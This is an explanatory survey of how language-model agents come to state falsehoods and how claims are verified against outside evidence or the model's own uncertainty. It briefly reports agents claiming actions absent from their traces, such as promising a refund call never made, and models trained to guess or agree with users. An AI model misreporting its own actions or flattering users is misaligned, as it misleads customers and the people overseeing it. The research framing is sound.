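# Fact verification for language-model agents

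## How agents come to state falsehoods, and what checking them involves

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot uses such a model to reply to messages. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it may call a tool, which is an outside program such as a search engine, a customer database or an email account. The tool's output goes back into the model's input, and the model uses it to choose its next step.

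Two tools, retrieval and agent memory, are especially important here. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and copies the best matches into the model's input, so that the model can answer from them as well as from what it learned in training. Agent memory is a store of notes that the agent extracts from past interactions, keeps outside the model and looks up later. The model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so anything an agent seems to remember about a customer comes from these notes.

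The software around the model usually keeps a record of the run, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent trace. The trace contains the instructions, searches, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations, messages to other agents and the final answer. Provenance is the record of where a particular stored fact or claim came from.

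### Five claims from a support agent

Suppose a customer wants to return an appliance to an online shop, and the shop's support agent replies, "Your order arrived on 3 May. Our refund window is 30 days. You told us you prefer store credit. The maker recalled this model in April. I have opened the refund."

Each sentence is a claim, a statement that someone can check separately. The customer will probably trust all five equally, but the grounds for them differ greatly.

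| Claim | What could settle it | How it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrived on 3 May | The shop's order database | The agent read the dispatch date |
| The refund window is 30 days | The policy document | Appliances have a 14-day window |
| The customer prefers store credit | A note in the agent's memory | The customer said so once, about a gift |
| The maker recalled this model in April | The outside world, for instance the maker's notice | The recall covered a different model |
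| The agent has opened the refund | The log of the agent's own tool calls | The agent never made the call |

In this field, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that the model's evidence does not support. The definition covers failures of both factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is agreement with the world. If the maker recalled nothing in April, the fourth sentence fails on factuality, whatever the agent had read. Faithfulness is agreement with the material in front of the model, whether or not that material is true. If the policy document gives 14 days and the agent writes 30, the second sentence is unfaithful. An unfaithful sentence can still be true. If the shop extended its window to 30 days last week and nobody updated the document, the agent's sentence is correct, and a faithful one would have misled the customer.

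### Where the falsehoods come from

Part of the trouble starts in the training of the model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tie the production of false statements to the easier-looking job of recognising them. Take a test set, half of it valid statements and half random errors, and let the model label as valid whatever it considers probable enough. If it mislabels a share *m* of them, then the share *g* of errors in the text it generates obeys

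*g* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*e* − *δ*

where *v* and *e* are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that are possible, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Birthdays show the bound at work. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so *v*/*e* is tiny, *δ* is usually small after the first stage of training, and no pattern lets the model work out a date it has not learned. A related result puts a number on this: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument assumes training text with no errors in it at all.

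Later training could teach the model to abstain (decline to answer) instead of guessing. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a score but never lower it, so developers who tune their models to score well also tune them to guess. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), training on human ratings adds another pressure because raters prefer answers that agree with them. A customer who insists that the parcel came on 3 May can therefore push the model towards agreeing.

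Agents can go wrong in the same ways as chatbots, and in other ways too. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), sorts agents' errors by the stage at which they arise. In a reasoning hallucination, the agent misreads the goal or plans badly, such as by recommending a restaurant known for very spicy crayfish to someone taking elderly relatives to dinner. In an execution hallucination, it calls a tool that does not exist, makes up a parameter, or claims to have finished a step it never performed. In a perception hallucination, it misperceives its input, for example by placing a chair to the left of a bookshelf when the picture shows it on the right. In a memorization hallucination, it retrieves the wrong note or damages its stored memory. An agent asked to cancel tomorrow morning's meetings might also delete the afternoon's. Communication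 hallucinations arise between agents. In the survey's example, a request for a "code review" reaches the last agent in a chain as "old review".

This is a sensible way to sort errors when repairing an agent. It is less useful for checking a finished message, because the sentence "Your order arrived on 3 May" looks the same whether the agent misread the database or never opened it. Checking depends on where the evidence is, so the table above is organized by the evidence's location.

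*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models as customer-service agents for a simulated shop and airline. Another model played the customer, and a judge model checked each conversation for false statements. In the shop, GPT-5 misreported data from the system in 3% of conversations, Kimi-K2-Thinking in 9% and Mistral-Large-3 in 41%. Even GPT-5, the strongest of the three, misstated the shop's policy in 17% of conversations, compared with 20% for Kimi and 34% for Mistral. False claims about the agent's own actions were rarer, at 1%, 3% and 7% respectively, though Mistral's rate rose to 21% for the airline.

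These models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better. The judge was GPT-5 itself, which is not ideal, but human reviewers confirmed 89% of the 150 judgments they checked. The more lasting result may be that ordinary scoring missed most of these failures. Between 27% and 78% of the tasks that the benchmark counted as successes contained some violation, though violations also include forbidden actions and unanswered questions. GPT-5 repeatedly committed to an action after the customer confirmed and then never issued the tool call, which matches the support agent's last sentence. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, uses the label "action hallucination" for claiming an action that is absent from the trace, and a separate label for declaring a task complete when the evidence is against it.

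### What becomes of an error

A chatbot's false statement does harm when someone believes it, as happened with the lawyers who filed invented court citations, but an agent can act on a falsehood before anyone reads it. For example, an agent that has the wrong delivery date may pay out a refund that the shop does not owe.

Errors made early in a run can also be hard to find afterwards. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that mislabels three regions in its first step and passes the labels to a Python program, which then returns a wrong answer. They collected 693 runs, averaging 7.6 steps each, and tested whether 13 models could identify the step where each run first went wrong. The best model identified the correct step in 41.1% of runs. On errors in tool use, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%. The cases are deliberately hard, because they excluded every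 run on which four judge models agreed. Even human annotators at first agreed on the step only 78% of the time.

One agent's error can become another agent's input. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in chains of three agents, each reading what the earlier ones had written. A hallucination score between 0 and 1 fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) instead presents a mathematical model that assumes errors grow, with confidence in unsupported claims rising as more agents adopt them.

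This result has two limitations. The averages that Jamshidi and colleagues report imply that GPT-5.3 always came first in these chains and Llama-3-70B always third, so some of the fall may reflect differences between the models rather than the chain. The topics were also general ones, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, on which a later model can correct an earlier one from its own training. It couldn't do the same for an error about when a particular parcel arrived, because its training wouldn't have covered that.

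Errors that enter memory cause the slowest harm. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted one false statement in the third turn of 15-turn conversations with two small models. One turn later, this had raised the share of ordinary answers containing the error by 58 percentage points in one model and 64 in the other. After twelve turns the effect had shrunk to 4 and 7 points, but the error faded more slowly from the memory store, and a direct question could still bring it up. In one of the models, false preferences lasted longest, which is a concern for agents that make claims such as "You told us you prefer store credit". Restoring the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, while correcting only the conversation removed 27.5%.

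The damage a bad note does depends heavily on what else the agent can see. In the experiments of *MemDoctor* (2026), distorted records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else supported the right answer, but by only 10 when another record or a saved image did. Agents also write new notes based on old ones, which can copy a fault from one note to another. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction. A faulty rule shapes what the agent does, the agent later writes down a lesson from what it did, and this second note still contains the fault after the first is deleted.

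### Verifiers, verdicts and error rates

A verifier is any program, model or person that receives a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, write this as a function *D*(*y*, *E*), the probability that the claim *y* is false given the evidence *E*. The formula doesn't include who wrote the claim, so a sentence about the refund window is treated the same whether a clerk or a model wrote it. Su and colleagues contrast this with methods that also use signals from inside the model, such as how uncertain it was while writing, and find that the two approaches catch different errors.

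Most verifiers return one of a few labels, and the usual three come from *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators made by rewriting sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They judged whether the sentences selected as evidence, without their own knowledge of the world, gave strong reason to believe the claim true or false. For example, the sentence "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer" does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships, so the correct label is "lacking enough information".

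The corresponding verdicts are supported, contradicted, and not settled by the evidence. The verdict can depend on how complete the evidence is. If the agent's memory has no note about store credit, the claim about the customer's preference is not settled, since the customer may have stated it without the agent writing it down. If the log captures every call and has no refund call, then "I have opened the refund" is contradicted.

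Evidence also has to bear on whether the claim is true; it isn't enough that it helped produce the claim. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. Similarly, a trace may show that the agent opened the policy document just before it wrote "30 days", but someone still has to read the document to check whether it supports that figure.

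Verifiers sometimes pass unsupported claims and reject supported ones. Suppose the support agent makes 100 claims in a day. The evidence supports 80 of them and either contradicts or doesn't settle the other 20. If the verifier passes 5 of those 20 as supported, its false support rate is 5/20, or 25%. If it also rejects 8 of the 80 supported claims, its false rejection rate is 8/80, or 10%. Neither rate is enough to judge a verifier by itself, because one that passes every claim has a false rejection rate of zero.

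The same two rates can also produce a much higher share of false alarms when the agent makes fewer errors. If a better agent makes 1,000 claims and only 20 lack support, the verifier still catches 15 of those 20, but it also rejects 98 of the 980 supported claims. Now 98 of its 113 alarms are false, and the staff who handle them will be tempted to stop reading them.

People who work on these systems disagree about where the checking should happen. One view is that a verifier should look up every claim in outside sources before anyone relies on it. Another is that the model's own uncertainty can identify most of the statements that need attention, with far less work. A third is that much of what an agent asserts concerns records, rules and its own actions, which ordinary software can check exactly. A fourth is that facts should be checked before they enter memory, while the evidence is still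 at hand. A fifth is that memories should be checked when the agent retrieves them, because a note that was true in May may be false by August.

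## The case for checking each claim against outside evidence

On the strictest of these views, a claim counts as verified only when evidence from outside the agent supports it. A language model writes a guess as fluently as something it learned from a thousand documents, so a customer can't tell from the wording of a reply what it is based on. When asked whether its own sentence is true, the model relies on the same training, with the same gaps. A manufacturer's recall notice doesn't depend on that training and may have been published after it ended. A customer who doubts the agent can also read the notice.

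The evidence has to be independent. If a blog got its news of a recall from a chatbot, the blog is not further evidence of the recall, and five news sites that reprint one press release count as one source.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Systems that follow this view generally split a text into claims, make each claim understandable alone, drop any that nobody could check, search for evidence, judge the claim, and then correct or flag it. The support agent's sentence "The maker recalled this model in April" can go through all of these steps.

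Most sentences contain more claims than the support agent's, so splitting them usually comes first. In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) use the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in 1921. Their program splits the sentence at "and", then replaces the "He" at the start of the second claim with Einstein's name so that the claim can be looked up. It also compares the names, dates and numbers before and after the split, because a claim that loses one of them can get the opposite verdict. These repairs follow fixed rules, which are more dependable than a language model repairing its own split. Tran and colleagues show that a model doing this can create new compound claims while removing old ones.

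The recall sentence is already a single claim, but the meaning of "the maker", "this model" and "April" depends on the conversation. Suppose the order record shows a dishwasher called the Norvik D40 (an invented product) and the year is 2026. The claim becomes "Norvik recalled the D40 dishwasher in April 2026". This step is risky because if the program fills in the wrong model, every later step will check the wrong claim.

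Next, the system drops anything that evidence can't settle, such as an apology or an opinion about store credit. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) keep only claims that describe a single event or state, with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. They found 2.31 such claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in its creative stories. The order of the steps varies between systems. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model filter first, then resolve references, note how the parts of the sentence relate, and finally split the sentence.

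VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query and keeps the title and snippet of up to ten results. It counts a claim as supported if the results support every part of it, and as contradicted if they contradict at least one part. Any other claim is inconclusive, including one with a part on which the results disagree.

Suppose the search for the D40 turns up a Norvik notice from April 2026 that matches the claim's maker and month but lists the D45. If this was Norvik's only recall that month and the notice lists every affected model, it contradicts the claim, and the agent can tell the customer that the recall covers a different dishwasher. If the result is a news item that mentions the D45 as an example, the claim remains unsettled, and the agent should leave it out or pass it to the staff. Most of the systems described below produce verdicts but don't decide how the agent should act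 on them, because researchers built them to score models, which requires only the verdicts.

Search results often fail to settle a claim. Annotators working for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with their search results and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. The later experiments merge the last two groups into "unsupported". That is reasonable for scoring, but some of the claims labeled unsupported are probably true. One example is the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which was labeled unsupported because no snippet mentioned both parts of the claim together. An agent that applies the strict view exactly will withhold many true statements of this kind.

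### From FActScore to FIRE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for this work. They break a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and count how many of them a chosen source supports. For a response *y* with a list *A* of atomic facts, and a knowledge source *C*,

*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ 1[*C* supports *a*]

where the sum runs over the facts *a* in *A*, and the bracket counts 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, so Min and colleagues used those. A support agent's reply doesn't, because a false recall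 notice is much worse than a wrong colour.

Min and colleagues had human annotators check the factual accuracy of biographies that language models wrote about 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which used a search engine, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. Because annotation cost $4 per biography, the researchers also tried language models as judges, and the results are some of the clearest early evidence for using outside sources. ChatGPT estimated InstructGPT's score at 82.1% when it had no passages to read, nearly double the annotators' 42.5%. Its estimate was 47.6% when it was given passages from Wikipedia.

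The best automatic estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores, but an estimate can be close even when many individual verdicts are wrong. A judge that guesses at random will estimate 50%, which misses InstructGPT's true score by only 7.5 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, but a customer who receives a wrong verdict is still misinformed.

FActScore also lets a model raise its score by saying less. SAFE, a system that Wei, Yang and colleagues presented in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a measure of completeness. VeriScore later adopted this measure. If a response contains |*C*| claims (*C* now stands for the set of claims), of which *S* have support, and a full answer in that field should contain *K*, then

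precision *P* = *S*/|*C*|, recall *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

SAFE was thorough but expensive. It could make 13 calls to check one claim: two to a language model to make the claim self-contained and test its relevance, five more to the model to write search queries, five to Google, and a final one to the model for the verdict. It also extracted many claims that weren't worth checking, such as "3.2 is a number". VeriScore avoids much of this by using the surrounding sentences as context and extracting only verifiable claims. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Researchers still use VeriScore; *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 to extract and judge claims.

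Other work cut the cost of individual steps. For the judging step, *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write realistic factual errors and trained a model of 770 million parameters to catch them. The small model matched GPT-4's accuracy at 400 times lower cost, but it must be given the right document. *FIRE* (2024) reduced unnecessary searching by having its model either give a verdict or search again after each round. Compared with earlier systems, this cut the cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 and the cost of searching by a factor of 16.5, with slightly better accuracy. *VeriFastScore* (2025) collected evidence for all the sentences in a batch, then had one specially trained model extract and judge the claims together.

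Searching again doesn't guarantee finding the right page. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a FIRE-style agent on 63 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark and 55 from the ClimateCheck benchmark. The agent was more accurate than a single search on AVeriTeC (47.6% versus 38.1%) but less accurate on ClimateCheck (56.4% versus 60.0%). The ClimateCheck difference is only two claims, so it may mean nothing. When the same model was given the correct evidence directly, its accuracy was 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on ClimateCheck. Most of the agent's errors on AVeriTeC were therefore due to what its searches returned.

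Commercial search engines also change their rankings without notice, so when a verdict changes from one month to the next, researchers can't easily tell whether the judge or the search engine caused it. In *FactSearch*, Fang and Mackenzie (2026) therefore run the search engine themselves, with settings that others can reproduce.

### EAVer: one model runs the whole check

Most of these systems check claims one at a time, although related claims tend to need the same pages. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer* that, on one set of model answers, earlier systems of this kind ran between 36 and 104 searches per answer, and between 24% and 67% of the links they retrieved were repeats.

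Their own system, from September 2026, uses a single model for the whole job. The model first lists the claims in the answer. It labels each one with high, medium or low confidence and a key naming its main subject, so claims about Einstein's birthplace, nationality and prize all get the key "einstein". Claims with the same key form a group. If every claim in a group has high confidence, the model gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it runs a search for the group, condenses the results into a one-line memo and then judges every claim in the group, including those it had marked high. The memo stays in the model's input, so the model can use it when judging later claims. Two sentences about the Norvik recall, one giving its date and one describing the free repair, would require one search.

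Giving a model a search tool doesn't teach it when to doubt a plausible claim, so Zheng and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate worked examples from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude received each text with the correct claims and verdicts, which the smaller models did not get. It had to reach those verdicts through common knowledge or real searches of a fixed collection of 1.1 million passages, without mentioning that it had the answers. Automatic checks discarded any example with a wrong verdict, a missing memo, more than eight searches or a reference to the answer key, leaving 1,447 examples with 19,334 verdicts. Because Claude already knew the verdicts, it might have written justifications that the evidence only partly supported, but human experts approved 98% of the examples they sampled.

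An optional second training stage addresses runs in which the model found good enough evidence but still gave a wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues made 794 pairs, each containing the original run and a copy with only the wrong verdicts changed. They trained the model to prefer the corrected copy, using a loss computed only on the words "supported" and "unsupported". About half the pairs correct a wrongly accepted claim and half a wrongly rejected one, so the model can't do well just by rejecting more. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, this stage lowered the false support rate from 38.5% to 34.2%.

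The main comparison leaves out this second stage and uses two benchmarks. The VeriFastScore benchmark has 22,532 claims labeled automatically by VeriScore. FaStFact-Bench has 6,954 claims labeled by humans, none of which were used in training. Macro-F1 averages a verifier's scores on supported and unsupported claims, so a verifier that marks every claim as supported does badly.

| Verifier | Searches per text | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore benchmark | False support rate, VeriFastScore benchmark | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False support rate, FaStFact-Bench |
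|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no search | – | 49.5 | 89.2% | 54.3 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4.1, no search | – | 61.3 | 74.2% | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | – | 65.1 | 68.8% | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 56.6% | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 64.0% | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 55.5% | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 64.0% | 69.3 | 48.1% |
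| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38.3% | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 73.4 | 41.6% | 74.1 | 35.9% |

Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims on one benchmark and 42% on the other. This supports checking each claim against outside evidence, since even a strong model misses many unsupported claims when it relies only on its training. EAVer used about 3 searches per text, compared with about 107 for SAFE, and had the best macro-F1 on both benchmarks using a much smaller model than Claude.

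Its lead on false support is less clear. VeriFastScore had the lower rate on the benchmark that shares its name, at 38.3% against 41.6%, though its developers had trained it on similar data. On FaStFact-Bench the two are within half a point. The comparison also warrants some caution. The scoring counts only claims whose wording resembles a labelled claim, so a claim that a system never extracted doesn't affect its rates. EAVer's standard prompt includes the approximate number of claims in the text, which may help it extract the right ones. SAFE and FIRE have almost identical results on the VeriFastScore benchmark, which is odd for systems that search so differently.

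The table also shows that adding a search engine to a model isn't enough to make it a better verifier. The FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE rows all use GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, so they can be compared with GPT-4.1 without search. On FaStFact-Bench, three of the four passed fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4.1 did alone, but all four had a lower macro-F1. Apparently they became stricter and rejected more supported claims as well. The pipelines also split texts differently, so search may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

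On FaStFact-Bench, the full EAVer system used 4.1 searches per text and had a false support rate of 35.9%. Removing grouping raised these to 6.4 and 39.4%. Removing the memos raised the false support rate to 40.3%. Removing the confidence rule raised searches to 7.7 per text, but the false support rate only to 36.1%. This suggests that the confidence rule mostly reduces searches, while reusing evidence also improves the verdicts.

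EAVer's accuracy does not rise steadily with its confidence. On the VeriFastScore benchmark, it judged 85.1% of its high-confidence claims correctly, 67.3% of the medium ones and 80.4% of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence claims are often deceptively familiar. A search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 returns pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can easily pick the wrong year. Claims about obscure names lead to narrower queries and better pages.

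EAVer does not strictly follow the rule that every claim be checked against outside evidence. When it has high confidence in a whole group of claims, it passes them based on its training alone. A shop that wanted to apply the rule strictly to recalls would have to force a search for every claim about a recall.

### How small should a claim be?

Nearly all of these systems split sentences into smaller claims, though researchers disagree about whether they should. Supporters argue that errors in long sentences are easy to miss. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been misleading. Smaller claims also make more precise search queries and let the agent see which words to correct.

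But splitting can lose the relation between facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A verifier can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether one led to the other. (Agents that condense conversations into memory notes can lose relations in the same way.)

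The same error can occur if a system splits the recall claim into "Norvik recalled the D40" and "Norvik announced a recall in April 2026". A 2023 notice supports the first part, the April notice about the D45 supports the second, and the system passes a false claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a sound split may change what readers infer from the text.

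Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, call this error patchwork aggregation, and they measured how splitting a claim affects accuracy. They had three small models, with between 4 and 9 billion parameters, check claims from four datasets. In one condition, the model judged the claim directly. In another, it filled in six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), looked for evidence for each and combined the results. In a third, it also compared the evidence with the full claim before giving a verdict.

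Filling in slots sharply reduced accuracy on short claims. On FEVER, a dataset of claims rewritten from Wikipedia, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Going back to the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where filling in slots had lowered accuracy, this step recovered about half of the loss.

The slots did improve the match between verdicts and evidence. Dey and Collomosse used a separate model to judge how often the passage behind a "supported" verdict implied the claim. When Llama3.1-8B judged claims directly on a dataset called DP, it was right 67.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts rested on a passage that implied the claim. With the slots, accuracy fell to 51.4% and that share rose to 72.5%. A right verdict with the wrong passage behind it is a poor basis for a citation, so anyone who wants to show readers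 the evidence may accept some loss of accuracy.

When Dey and Collomosse replaced the six slots with ordinary atomic claims, Gemma2-9B reached 93.3% on FEVER, better than with no splitting at all, so splitting in general was not to blame for the earlier drop. Atomic splitting leaves a short claim mostly unchanged, while the slots force a structure on it. Even so, atomic splitting lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about five points on one of the other datasets.

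Whether splitting a claim into pieces helps depends partly on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each piece came with its own matching evidence. When every piece got the same evidence as the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset performance dropped by about 7 points. Splitting seems to help when it leads to better searches, and much less when the verifier's evidence is already fixed.

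*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only the sentences that seem to need it. The system finds the people, things and dates in a sentence and draws a graph of which ones the sentence connects. It checks the sentence whole unless the graph falls into separate parts or two items are more than three links apart. In those cases, it checks each connection separately, using the full sentence as context. If it can't settle a connection, it writes a fuller claim around it and searches again.

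They tested ElementCheck with five underlying models on 5,020 sentences from long model answers and on two scientific benchmarks. The overall score multiplies the share of sentences a system covers by its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences). With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck scored 52.4, SAFE 51.6 and VeriScore 47.4. With Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck led VeriScore by more, 65.9 to 54.1. Part of this lead comes from covering more sentences. On the 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, they distinguished supported from unsupported sentences about equally well (73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore). ElementCheck was better at separating contradicted sentences from unsettled ones, which a support agent needs to do when deciding whether to correct a sentence or leave it out.

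The second search helped more than the graph. Without the graph, GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of unsupported sentences when it read ten search results once, and 89% when it read twenty. Letting it return to the doubtful connections, write a new claim and search again lowered this to 48%. The graph then cut the share of sentences that needed this treatment from 59% to 21%, with no loss of balanced accuracy. But random or length-based selection of which sentences to split came within one point of the graph.

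Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to split claims into small units without losing their context. Their example is the statement that France, as of 2026, has a population of 64.5 million excluding its overseas departments. Splitting off "France has a population of 64.5 million" loses the date and the exclusion. VeriScore keeps the sentence whole, so a wrong year fails the entire claim. TriQua stores a core of subject, relation and object ("France", "has population of", "64.5 million") and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers. The verifier checks the core and qualifiers together and marks the part that is wrong. The core and each qualifier count as one unit each, so a wrong year gives a score of two thirds.

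On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 7.9 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with 8.7 to 9.0 for VeriScore. The gain is small, and the test somewhat favours TriQua because the human scores also come from counting small facts. Partial credit can also be misleading for an agent. A recall notice with the right dishwasher but the wrong month does the customer little harm, but naming the wrong dishwasher is a serious error even if the notice scores two thirds.

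In TriQua's own tests, judging short claims whole worked better than splitting them. On a benchmark that supplies the evidence with each claim, Qwen3.5-397B scored an F1 of 86.2 when it judged claims whole, 85.9 with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, the gap between whole claims and TriQua grew to about four points. A claim is rejected if any of its parts is rejected, so each extra part adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. Liu and colleagues point out that small claims might have an advantage in an open search, which this test doesn't measure because the evidence is supplied.

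Given these results, the safest approach for the support agent is probably to search for evidence using small claims, then judge the whole sentence. It can search separately for D40 recalls and for Norvik's April notices, but before it tells the customer anything, it should find a single notice that covers the maker, the model and the month.

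## The case for relying on the model's own uncertainty

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow, and much of the work only confirms what the model already had right. Some researchers therefore start with the model's own uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each word it could write next, and when it is guessing, the probability tends to spread over several incompatible answers. The model prints only one of them, but a program can detect the uncertainty by asking the question again or by reading the model's internal state. Developers can also train the model to decline to answer when it is uncertain. None of these methods requires a search engine or a document that covers the claim.

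A model that never learned a person's birthday will probably give several different dates if someone asks it five times, but it will give the same date every time if the question is about Einstein's birthday.

### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, turns this into a test. The program keeps the model's original answer and has the model answer the same prompt several more times, with some randomness in the choice of words. It then compares each sentence *s* of the original with the *N* new answers. In one version, a small model trained to recognise contradictions does the comparing, and the sentence's score is the average

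score(*s*) = (1/*N*) Σ P(answer *n* contradicts *s*)

SelfCheckGPT gives each sentence a score, and a high score marks the sentence as a probable hallucination. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) ran an upgraded version on FELM, a set of 847 questions and answers in which human annotators had marked the errors. The upgraded version caught 54% of the false sentences, but only 41% of the sentences it flagged were false. A GPT-4 judge with retrieved reference material caught 39% of the false sentences, and 63% of the sentences it flagged were false. The judge's results date from 2023, so they probably understate what a current model could do with the same material.

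Semantic entropy, from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), compares the meanings of whole answers. The program samples several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes

*SE* = − Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the probability that an answer falls into group *c*. The simplest estimate of *p*(*c*) is the share of samples in the group.

Suppose the support agent's model answers "When did Norvik recall the D40?" five times, with "April 2026", "In April 2026", "It was April of 2026", "March 2026" and "October 2025". The first three mean the same thing, so the groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and

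*SE* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The entropy is 0 if all five answers have the same meaning and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five have different meanings. Without grouping answers by meaning, the program would compute 1.61 for any five different wordings, even if three of them agreed. A developer picks a threshold above which the agent declines to answer or looks the answer up.

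### Probes and Chain-of-Verification

Sampling five answers costs about five times as much as writing one. A probe avoids this by reading the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. To build one, researchers collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, record the activations *h* for each, and fit a small classifier. In its simplest form the classifier is

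P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. After that, each check takes one small calculation, which can run while the model is still writing. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, describe work by Obeso and colleagues (2025) that used such probes to spot invented names in long answers as they appeared. The main practical limit is access. A shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations.

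Chain-of-Verification, by Dhuliawala and colleagues, needs only the model's text. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the facts in it, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York City might list Hillary Clinton. If it then answers "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" without the draft in view, it may well write "Chicago" and remove her from the list. Hiding the draft matters because a model that can see its earlier mistake tends to repeat it. The method works only when the model learned the right fact in training but failed to use it in the draft.

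### VeriFY: training a model to check itself

Chain-of-Verification adds several calls to every answer. Altinisik and colleagues try to build the same habit into the model through training. Their method, VeriFY, creates training examples in five steps:

1. The model answers a trivia question. Say it names Jane Austen as the author of *Middlemarch*.
2. A larger model writes a question that probes this answer, such as "Which novels did Jane Austen write?"
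3. The original model answers the new question without seeing its first answer.
4. With that question and answer in view, it answers the original question again, and this time may name George Eliot, the real author.
5. A judge model compares the two answers to the original question. If they agree, the example ends with the answer. If they conflict, it ends with an abstention.

The rule is cautious, since the model abstains here even though its second answer was right. Altinisik and colleagues keep an example only if the first answer was correct and the judge found agreement, or if the first answer was wrong and the judge found a conflict. They then train the model on the whole sequence, so it learns to write the probing question and the judgment itself.

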